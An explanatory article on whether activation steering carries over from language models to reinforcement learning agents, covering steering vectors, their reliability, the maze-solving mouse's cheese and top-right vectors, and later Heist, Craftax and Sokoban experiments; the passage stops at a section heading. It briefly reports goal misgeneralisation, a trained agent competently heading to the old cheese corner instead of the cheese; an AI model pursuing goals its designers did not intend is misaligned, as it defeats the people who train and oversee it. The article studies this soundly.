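# Do activation steering techniques transfer from language models to reinforcement learning agents?

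## What is activation steering, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by editing the numbers inside it while it runs. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a camera image, into an output through a stack of layers, each of which computes an array of numbers from the array before it. These numbers are called activations, and they vary with the input. The weights, which determine how each layer computes its activations, are fixed once training ends. Steering adds a vector to the activations at some layer, and the remaining layers compute from the result. It leaves the weights and the input unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input.

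Most research on steering concerns large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots. The usual aims are to make a model flatter its user less, refuse more or fewer requests, or answer more truthfully. A reinforcement learning agent is a network that has learned by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward, such as moves in a game or torques at the joints of a simulated robot. Steering would be useful there because a network that maps screen pixels to joystick positions has no input for requests, whereas a chatbot can be asked to behave differently. Historically, the technique moved from agents to language models. On LessWrong's *Activation Engineering*, a topic page on an online forum, the post about a vector that sent a maze-solving agent to the top right dates from March 2023, six weeks before the post about one for the language model GPT-2-XL.

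### The recipe in language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token, which every layer takes as input and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a model researchers often test, it holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

Steering starts with contrasting inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour of interest and one that does not. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They ran the model on both versions and recorded the residual stream at the answer token in layer 13. With h⁺ for the activation on the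 matching answer and h⁻ for the activation on the other, the steering vector over N such pairs is

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

The difference of means is the average activation on one set of inputs minus the average on the other. Estimating it takes little data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, used cosine similarity to compare vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For most of the 36 behaviours, 150 pairs were enough to exceed 0.95.

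Researchers can also get a direction from a linear probe, which is a linear model trained to predict a label from activations. A probe trained by logistic regression, for instance, estimates the probability of the label as σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, b is a learned constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight vector w is the probe direction, and researchers can add it to activations just as they add a difference of means. The two directions can differ because a difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a probe also accounts for how each group spreads out around its centre. They roughly coincide when the spread is the same in every direction.

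The edit itself is a single addition at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

For example, suppose a layer has just two activations and the concept is agreement with the user. The layer computes (3, 0) and (5, 2) on two prompts that end in agreement, and (0, 2) and (2, 4) on two that end in disagreement. The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 3), and their difference is v = (3, −2). If a new prompt gives h = (2, 2) and α = 0.5, the edited activation is (3.5, 1). If the later layers score the answer "yes" as twice the first number minus the second, the edit raises the score from 2 to 6. A probe would give a slightly different vector. The first number is 3 more than the second in both agreeing prompts and 2 less in both disagreeing prompts, so the direction that separates the groups with the widest gap is (1, −1).

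The random-vector control tests whether adding any vector of the same length as v would have changed the score as much. Here the random vector is (2, 3), which is as long as v and at right angles to it. Adding it at the same strength gives (3, 3.5) and a score of 2.5. The random vector moved the score by 0.5, while the steering vector moved it by 4, which is evidence that the direction matters.

Researchers don't know beforehand which layer and strength will work in a real model, so they have to search. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first tried every layer of four language models at strengths of +1 and −1, then tested nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2. The best layers were a third to halfway up in two Llama models and Mistral 7B, but about two thirds of the way up in Qwen2.5 7B. Raj then fixed each chosen layer and strength and tested them on new questions,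 measuring the matching answer's share of the total probability the model gave to the two answer options. The learned vectors raised that share by 0.124 on average. Three kinds of control vectors had effects near zero: random vectors of equal length, vectors made from the same examples with the labels of each pair flipped at random, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated text as much as the learned vector did.

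These controls are weaker than they look. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly orthogonal to any given direction, so outperforming one is weak evidence. Vectors made from randomly flipped labels have the opposite problem, because they can be too similar to the real vector. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) replayed 960 interventions on the model Qwen3-14B and found that a quarter of the flipped-label vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and that their effect was strongly correlated with that similarity. Passing a random-vector control therefore rules out the explanation that any perturbation would have the same effect, but it leaves open whether the vector carries the named concept or only something correlated with it.

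*Activation Addition* (Turner et al., 2023) took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs of prompts and called the method contrastive activation addition. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) classifies both as difference-based methods.

### Why a direction should carry a concept

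Adding a vector makes sense only if concepts correspond to directions, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. The idea goes back to word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun's thesis distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong version, that they encode all or nearly all features this way. In the thesis, an ideal direction is the same in every context, the feature grows stronger with distance along it, and it is at right angles to the directions of other features, so that changing one feature does not change the others.

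Braun concludes that the strong version of the hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformers, but that the weak version has ample support. As counterexamples to the strong version, he cites small recurrent networks in which points at different distances from the origin along one axis represent different things, and language models that spread features over curved surfaces. The weak version is enough for steering if the feature of interest is one of the linear ones. That has to be checked case by case, and the hypothesis does not guarantee it for a network with a different architecture or training history.

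Directions overlap partly because of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that many features can share the same neurons and seldom interfere if each is active only rarely. As a result, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and a push along one direction may also affect others.

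A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that separates the features combined in an activation, rewriting it as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), it first computes feature strengths z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) from an activation x, where σ here is a function that sets small values to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each active feature. Each row of W_dec is a direction that a researcher can try to name. To steer the model, the researcher sets one feature's strength by hand and decodes the result. On AxBench, a benchmark in which a second model rates steered text for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept, Jørgensen and Hansen raised this method's score close to that of a light form of fine-tuning,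 though it remained below that of simply prompting the model.

Even a good direction need not act like a smooth dial. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model a language model's output as a probability that some concept c applies, given a text x:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

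where c′ is the absence of the concept. On their account, examples in the prompt add to the last term and steering shifts the first. The probability is an S-shaped function of the sum. Moving the sum from −4 to −3 therefore raises the probability only from about 2% to 5%, while moving it from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. Their fitted model predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B at steering strengths held out of the fit with a correlation of 0.98. A strength that appears to do nothing may thus sit just below one that does a great deal, which is a reason to distrust any negative result from a single value of α.

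### How a reinforcement learning policy differs

An agent chooses actions using a policy network, π(a|o), which takes an observation o and outputs an action a or a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected sum of discounted future rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next token of human text, and to do this well its activations must represent a vast range of things people write about. Training on reward encourages a policy network to represent only what helps it get reward, which is a much narrower range, and some of what it represents may not match any concept that people have a name for.

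The contrast is only partial. Companies also train chatbots with reinforcement learning after the text-prediction stage, and many robot policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward. The kind of training and the kind of network are separate variables, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other unless an experiment holds one of them fixed.

Policies are also often small, and their layout can be unlike a transformer's. A convolutional policy, common for games, stores its activations as a stack of grids, or channels, with one value for each location on the screen. A steering "vector" is then a whole stack of grids, and an edit's effect depends on where in the grid it is made. A recurrent policy carries a memory from one step to the next, so an edit to that memory can keep affecting the policy after the researcher stops applying it. Many such networks have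 no residual stream, so consecutive layers do not share a common space. A concept can also affect the output in far fewer ways, because an Atari game offers at most 18 actions, while Gemma 2, a Google language model, chooses among about 256,000 tokens.

An agent also acts in a closed loop, where its actions change what it observes next, so the effects of an edit return through its input. Text generation has a loop too, since each token becomes part of the context for the next, but that loop doesn't pass through an outside world. A hypothetical racing-game agent might encode its distance to the kerb in its activations and drive to keep that value at 2 metres. If an edit adds half a metre to the encoded distance, the car turns towards the kerb. As it gets closer, the encoded value falls, and the car settles 1.5 metres from the kerb. A test on single frames would not show that the edit reduces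 the actual distance, or that the sharp initial turn fades into a small constant offset.

Errors also compound in a loop, so a small rise in an agent's error rate can matter more than a slightly clumsy sentence in a chatbot's answer. If an edit raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 1% per step, and the steps are independent, the chance of surviving 500 steps drops from about 61% to under 1%.

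### How reliable steering is in language models now

Steering works in language models on average but often fails in particular cases, so it would be unfair to require it to be more reliable in agents than it is in language models.

Braun and colleagues tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat and recorded, for each question, whether steering raised the score of the answer that matched the behaviour relative to the other answer. On about a third of the questions, steering lowered that relative score. The share of such reversals ranged from 3% for the most steerable behaviours to 50% for the least. Rewording the training prompts made little difference, even though the resulting vectors sometimes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) similarly reports, for the same kind of behaviours,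 that about a quarter of prompts resist steering vectors at standard strengths. Very large strengths do shift the measured scores, but they often make the text incoherent or off-topic.

How well steering works depends on the model as much as on the prompt. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applied difference-of-means vectors at a fixed strength of α = 1 to six models and seven datasets. On an index where higher means better steering, the average was 0.39 for Gemma-2 2B and −0.01 for both Qwen-2.5 models. Letting the strength vary with each input raised the averages to 0.70 for Gemma and to 0.17 and 0.13 for the Qwen models, so the choice of α explains part of the failure, but clearly not all of it. Other techniques work no more consistently across models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods that do not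 use difference-of-means vectors on up to 36 language models and found no improvement in many of the models.

Across 109 settings, Raj found that the gain on validation questions strongly predicted the gain on new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that steering moved a third of questions the wrong way. Raj tuned the layer and strength and then averaged over each test set, whereas Braun and colleagues counted individual questions at a fixed layer. An average gain can be stable and positive even when steering backfires on a large minority of questions. Those failures matter more for an agent, because a single wrong move may end the game.

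Steering can also have unwanted side effects. Raj limited how much accuracy a steered model could lose on three general tests, then checked which settings still met the limit and kept their effect on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was no steering, and only 9 of the remaining 24 settings held up. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 held up. But the settings chosen under the three-point limit lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the selection, although the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. In free-form writing, steering increased and decreased flattery as intended, but steering with the hallucination vector in either direction increased hallucination. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours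 affected the others in three models, and found pairs where steering towards behaviour A strengthened behaviour B, but steering towards B suppressed A.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, testing 23 methods in all on two Gemma-2 models. On the smaller model, prompting raised the presence of a concept by 0.96 on a two-point scale and lowered relevance to the user's instruction by 0.11. Difference of means raised the concept's presence by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. Some newer methods with learned vectors had a larger effect than prompting, but they all had greater side effects overall. The ranking may change, because the study did not test the method from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which beats difference of means by 75% to 151% on AxBench and beats prompting on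 tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. The comparison with prompting hardly matters for most reinforcement learning agents, since they don't take prompts.

Braun and colleagues found two predictors of successful steering, which are more useful here than the failure rate because they might carry over to other networks. Steering worked better when the individual differences h⁺ − h⁻ pointed the same way as their average, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering direction. Both predictors take little compute to calculate before steering, and neither depends on the network handling text.

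Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a third predictor, based on what the rest of the network does with a direction. Billa fed an intermediate layer's activations directly into the model's output layer and counted how often the correct next token ranked first. Over 24 pairs of opposed concepts, the peak of this score predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The score can miss information that is present in a layer. For sequences such as the days of the week, a trained nonlinear readout recovered over 90% of the answers by layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but the direct readout stayed at zero until layer 18, and steering at the middle layer had no effect. Billa tested only single-token completions, and the measurement needs intermediate layers with the same shape as the last one, which transformers have but typical convolutional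 policies lack.

A vector's effect can also depend on which answers were more probable before steering. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. The same vector favoured incorrect answers on questions where those were more probable to begin with.

### Three claims inside the word "transfer"

The claim that steering transfers to agents has three versions of increasing strength, and evidence for a weaker version is often presented as proof of a stronger one.

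The weakest claim is that the quantity is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the policy's activations on observations not used to train the probe. The probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because a game-playing network computes its activations from the screen, and a probe on the raw pixels, or on an untrained copy of the network, may already do well. Only the improvement over such a baseline is evidence that training put the quantity there. Decodability also doesn't imply that the quantity influences behaviour. In the toy layer above, a probe separates agreement from disagreement perfectly, but if the later layers had computed the "yes" score as twice the first number plus three times the second, adding v would have left that score unchanged, since 2 × 3 + 3 × (−2) = 0.

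A stronger claim is that editing the direction changes the next action in the intended way. Researchers can test this by comparing the action probabilities with and without the edit on the same observation, then repeating the comparison with random vectors of equal size. They should report both the average shift and the share of observations on which the edit backfires. A share of one third would not be unusual by the standard of language models.

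The strongest claim is that the edit changes behaviour over a whole episode, from the first step to the end of the game or task, without destroying the agent's competence. The edit stays on throughout, so the agent's changed actions affect what it observes next, and the researcher has to measure both the intended behaviour and the reward. If an agent gathers fewer coins because it keeps walking into walls, it has become worse at the game, and the lower coin count is not evidence that its goal has changed. Raj's procedure adapts easily to this setting. The researcher decides in advance how much reward the steered agent may lose, chooses the layer and strength on one set of levels, and then tests that choice, unchanged, on levels that were not used in the search.

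## Can adding a vector change what a small maze-solving agent pursues?

The best-known example of steering a reinforcement learning agent uses a network that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that subtracting one vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and that adding another drew it to the top right corner. The network had learned entirely from reward, without text or human demonstrations. But these vectors have limits that language-model vectors mostly lack. It is also disputed whether they change what the agent pursues or only its information about where things are.

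### A mouse with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained the network to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues something its designers didn't intend. Each maze sits in a 25×25 grid, and smaller mazes are surrounded by solid wall to fill it. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The network receives the whole maze as a 64×64 pixel colour image and assigns a probability to moving in each of the four directions and to standing still. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory of earlier steps. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right 5×5 squares.

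Mini and colleagues tested the network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes the mouse went to the cheese, sometimes to the top right, where the cheese used to be, and occasionally to neither. The decision square is the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes with such a fork, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the two, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. It is odd that the straight-line distance from the fork matters once the number of steps is known, because the mouse has to follow the maze's paths.

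The team had published its first results in a forum post with the same title (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, March 2023). One reader warned that regression coefficients are unreliable when the predictors are correlated, as these are. Mini and colleagues later repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and the coefficients of the three distances never changed sign.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

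About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels of 16×16 values, or 32,768 numbers. The team moved the cheese around, looked at each channel, and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, is positive at the cheese's position and mostly negative elsewhere.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should redirect the mouse when the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze and change nothing when it is in the same place. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore depend mainly, but not entirely, on the cheese.

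A second test, which averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing the cheese channels' values with values from random mazes changed the probabilities by 1.26%, against 0.88% when the values came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's position made no clear difference there. The team had expected a wider gap for the cheese channels. Averaging probably narrows the gap, because from many squares the next step is the same whether the agent is heading for the cheese or the corner.

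The team could also redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese. Mini and colleagues set one of its values to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a square they had chosen, and left the other 32,767 numbers alone. The mouse often walked towards the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed

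P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

The score for a target square is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions on the shortest path to it. On 13×13 mazes, its average over all squares was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with a smaller edit of +1.0 in all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position.

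These averages are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without deviating only 2.6% of the time, although a mouse that hesitates or turns back can still arrive. The averages also hide large differences between squares. When Turner, Grietzer and colleagues edited the seven most effective channels, the path probability was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top right corner, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from that route. The edit raised the probability at every distance, but the mouse was likely to pass many of the easy squares even without it. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that such edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

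The feedback loop between the agent's actions and its observations causes little trouble here, though it could undo an edit in other agents. The policy has no memory and only the mouse moves, so the action probabilities at each square determine the odds of every route. Mapping these probabilities after an edit is therefore nearly equivalent to testing whole episodes, which would not be true in a game with moving enemies.

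### Two vectors from pairs of mazes

The cheese vector comes from a single pair of images. Let A(m, p, x) be the activations of the middle layer for maze m, with the cheese at p and the mouse at x. Let s be the starting square, and write ∅ for no cheese. The cheese vector is

c = A(m, p, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

and the edit replaces A with A + αc at every step, with α = −1 for subtraction. On the starting square the result is trivial, because A(m, p, s) − c is just A(m, ∅, s), the activations for the same maze without cheese. But the vector stays the same as the mouse moves, while the activations change, so the cancellation is no longer guaranteed.

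Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of heading for the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the probability of heading for the top right rose correspondingly. The mouse still moved competently, but to a different place. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the policy incoherent, according to Turner, Grietzer and colleagues.

Turner, who supervised the project, described the top-right vector in a second post on 31 March 2023. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse headed for the corner more often when an open path led all the way there. Turner opened such a path in a copy of the maze, m⁺, and took the difference

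t = A(m⁺, p, s) − A(m, p, s)

The two terms appear in this order in the paper's appendix but in the opposite order in its main text. Adding the top-right vector t in the original maze, where the extra path doesn't exist, drew the mouse to the top right. In maze 0, the effect was minor at a strength of 0.5 and strong at 1, and raising the strength to 5 added little. At a strength of 20, the mouse tended to go down or left from every square. The vector had no effect in one very small maze. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, and Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two didn't interfere.

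The opposite operations do little. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't keep it away from the corner. Turner wrote that he did not know why. Grietzer had suggested that the cheese vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. If so, subtracting the vector would remove the detection, but adding it would make no difference when the network already detects the cheese.

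The algebra at the starting square suggests a reason that covers both vectors. The two operations that work produce activations that the network would compute for a real maze:

A(m, p, s) − c = A(m, ∅, s)

A(m, p, s) + t = A(m⁺, p, s)

The two that fail produce 2A(m, p, s) − A(m, ∅, s) and 2A(m, p, s) − A(m⁺, p, s), which generally don't correspond to any maze. The later layers received only activations from real mazes during training, so training did not force them to respond sensibly to other activations. This can't be the whole explanation, because a value of +5.5 in channel 55 is also far outside the normal range and still redirects the mouse.

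The asymmetry doesn't hold in every network either. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network, placing the cheese within the top right n×n squares for n from 1 to 15. In the 6×6 version, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the one maze that Turner reports. Subtracting the vector worked in every version that ever detoured to reach the cheese, although the 2×2 version rarely did and was a doubtful case. The cheese vector's effect therefore isn't limited to one training run, but all 15 networks share an architecture, a training algorithm and a game.

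### Vectors tied to a place

A steering vector for a language model can be applied identically at many positions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues add the same vector at every token after the user's prompt. The cheese vector, by contrast, is an array of 128×16×16 numbers, with separate values for different parts of the image. Most of these values are zero because removing the cheese alters only a few pixels and each convolution passes information only a short distance. Even cheese in the middle of the image can affect at most 100 of the 256 positions in a channel at this depth.

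As a result, a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The vector from maze 0 did nothing in maze 3 but worked in maze 795, which has different walls and the cheese in the same position as maze 0. Mini and colleagues found that a vector usually still worked when the cheese was up to about two squares from its original position, though they based this on individual mazes rather than a count.

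The top-right vector transferred more widely, probably because the corner is in roughly the same place in all large mazes. The vector from maze 0 worked in maze 2, and in maze 28 it sent the mouse up and then right, though not quite to the corner. When Turner added a vector from maze 1, which is 3×3 squares, in the much larger maze 60, the mouse went to the middle. Small mazes sit in the centre of the image with wall all around, so the top right corner of a tiny maze is near the middle of a large one. If that is why the mouse went there, the top-right vector, too, encodes a position in the image rather than the general idea of a top right corner.

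Adding one vector of 128 numbers at all 256 positions would more closely match language-model practice. The aim would be for the edit to have the same effect wherever the cheese is, but the maze vectors don't show whether this would work.

### A changed goal or a false belief?

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader objected in the post's comments that the channel more plausibly encodes a belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change that belief but not the motivation. On this view, editing the channel gives the agent a false belief about the cheese's location, but the agent still pursues cheese.

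The team had two answers. First, several channels carry the cheese's position but affect behaviour differently. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore trigger its own cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions. Second, they rejected the contrast between motivation and belief. By "motivation" they meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. They argued that any motivation must consist of steps that don't look motivational when examined one at a time.

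The reader agreed that motivations reduce to simpler steps, but doubted that editing beliefs would give control over more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, a researcher can't reliably predict which false belief would lead it to, for example, put the red balls in the blue basket. Editing its values might work, if it has any that can be located. The team agreed, and said they were mainly interested in how training forms motivations and didn't think redirecting a very advanced agent this way was practical.

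The evidence on the cheese vector favours the reader's explanation. Another commenter pointed out that subtracting the vector from the pixels would erase the cheese from the picture, and predicted that subtraction would also work at any layer where the network is still decoding the image. Mini and colleagues concluded that subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at one location. The edited mouse behaved just as it did with the cheese taken away in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7, so the match is only approximate. The vector also failed to transfer to cheese in other places, which fits a false belief better than a changed goal, because a mouse that had lost interest in cheese would ignore it everywhere.

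The top-right vector is harder to classify. It derives from an observation of an open path to the corner, which does not exist in the original maze. Turner still thought it reasonable to say that the vector makes the network "want" the corner more, where wanting something means only that the policy steers towards it in some contexts. Almost any edit that redirects the mouse counts as a change of goal under this loose definition. Under a stricter test, one fixed edit would have to make the mouse avoid cheese wherever it is while still detecting it, and neither vector does this.

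### From the maze to GPT-2-XL

Turner tried the cheese vector in January 2023, as his first idea for interpreting the network. Work on a "truth vector" in language models had inspired it, so ideas moved in both directions between language models and reinforcement learning from the start. After seeing the vector work in a few mazes, he proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture, which is that difference vectors as simple as this one can deeply change a model's safety-relevant properties without retraining. His example was a "niceness vector", made from prompts that lead a model to give nice and not-nice answers.

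Turner also recorded his estimate of the probability that the method could quickly change what language models value. The estimate began at 60%, fell to 35% on 4 March because several other vectors had failed in the maze, and rose to 65% five days later after further results. The top-right vector had been a test of the conjecture. A colleague had argued that if the conjecture were true, more than one vector should work in the maze, and Turner gave himself a day to find a second.

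The subtraction method for finding steering vectors moved from the maze agent to language models. The post on steering GPT-2-XL appeared on 13 May 2023, after the two maze posts, although the formal papers came out in the opposite order, the language-model paper in August and the maze paper in October. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) kept the method almost unchanged, replacing the pair of mazes with a pair of prompts. Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, but they used optimisation, while the maze team needed only two runs of the network and a subtraction.

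*ActAdd steering language models without optimization* renamed the technique from "algebraic value editing", a more theory-laden term, to "activation addition". The new name describes the operation without assuming that it edits anything that should be called a value.

### Later tests of the idea

In July 2023 another researcher traced the mouse's attraction to the corner to particular channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network. In mazes like those used in training, the mouse almost always needs to go up to reach the cheese when channel 121 is high, and right when channel 73 is high. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, high values often indicate the way to the corner instead. At decision squares where channel 73 was high, the mouse went right in 98% of cases in both kinds of maze, but the cheese was to the right in 98% of the mazes like those in training and only 33% of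 the others.

The researcher then set channel 121 to zero for whole episodes in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This is good evidence that the channel causes upward moves, but weaker evidence about goals. The mouse rarely needs to go up in those mazes, so anything that discourages upward moves would help it reach the cheese.

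The conjecture also needs tests on other games, and the earliest attempt is inconclusive. *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a set of student slides by Wei, describes agents trained with PPO in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds. In one task, the agent must find a key and open a door. Wei computed a key vector in the same way as the cheese vector and reports that subtracting it made the agent avoid the key. But the slides give no numbers, and they list replicating the maze results in MiniGrid as future work. The agent sees only a limited area around itself, so the key changes position in its view as it moves, and a vector tied to one position should soon stop working. A successful replication would therefore have suggested that the vector does not depend on the key's position.

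*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a clear negative result from a later experiment. The agent was a transformer of about 5 million parameters, trained with PPO for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately from its activations, but probes on the raw observation did so just as well. Using the probe directions as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher was able to redirect it by changing its weights instead, fine-tuning a copy on a new reward, such as one for killing cows, and transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original agent, which then did as well on the new reward as the copy. Being a transformer was therefore not enough to make this reward-trained agent steerable. But the experiment doesn't isolate the reason for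 the failure, because the vectors came from probes rather than pairs of observations and the game is far more complicated than a maze.

The most detailed follow-up also used mazes, but with several targets. In the game Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, which open locks of the same colours, and finally a gem. The researchers used PPO to train a network with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15 for about 800 million steps. They then built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. It went to the blue key first 93% of the time, as it had learned to do when the locks required it.

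The researchers redirected the agent by adding one constant to every activation in a layer. In the fourth convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made it collect the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way around, although it more often collected nothing at extreme values of the constant. Vectors built like the cheese vector, to steer towards or away from one object, gave much less precise control. Because the constant is the same at every position, it doesn't depend on where the keys are. However, the researchers couldn't know beforehand which constant would select which object. Adding 0.3 in the second layer sent the agent to the red key in 75% of trials, whereas favouring that key in the fourth layer required subtraction.

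The effect comes from how the network represents the agent's progress. Its channels are strongly negative in parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a constant everywhere thus imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why subtraction leads to the red key, and the researchers had no firm answer. A more direct test supports the idea that activations near zero mark places the agent no longer needs to visit. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them.

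This network uses the same channels for all four objects, mainly with higher or lower values, whereas the mouse's network had channels specific to cheese. A linear probe on the third layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy, even though object-specific vectors steered poorly. To check whether superposition was hiding separate features for each object, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the third and fourth layers. The autoencoders preserved nearly all of the agent's performance but found the same shared code, and a single feature could redirect the agent to different objects when set to different strengths. Most of those strengths were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they may exploit responses that the network never uses in play. The experiment with the arms of the cross used zero, which is within the normal range, so it is better evidence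 for how this agent chooses where to go.

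## Do probe directions in a planning agent control its plan?

The cheese and top-right vectors were tied to particular parts of the image. Experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban used much smaller vectors, with one number per channel, which researchers can add at any square of the board. Unlike the mouse, the Sokoban agent has a memory where it stores moves it will make dozens of steps later, so editing that memory might change a whole plan and not just the next move.

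### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The mistake may not become apparent until many moves later, which makes the game a common test of planning.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its convolutional layers has 32 channels laid out like the board, so each layer has 32 activations for every square. The network is recurrent, and each layer passes two arrays to the next step, a cell state that serves as memory and a hidden state that is the layer's output. The most studied version has three such layers, which run three times before every move.

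DRC agents have no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure, but they solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps at the start, as expected if they use the time to plan. All the agents described here learned from reward alone.

### Reading a plan from single squares

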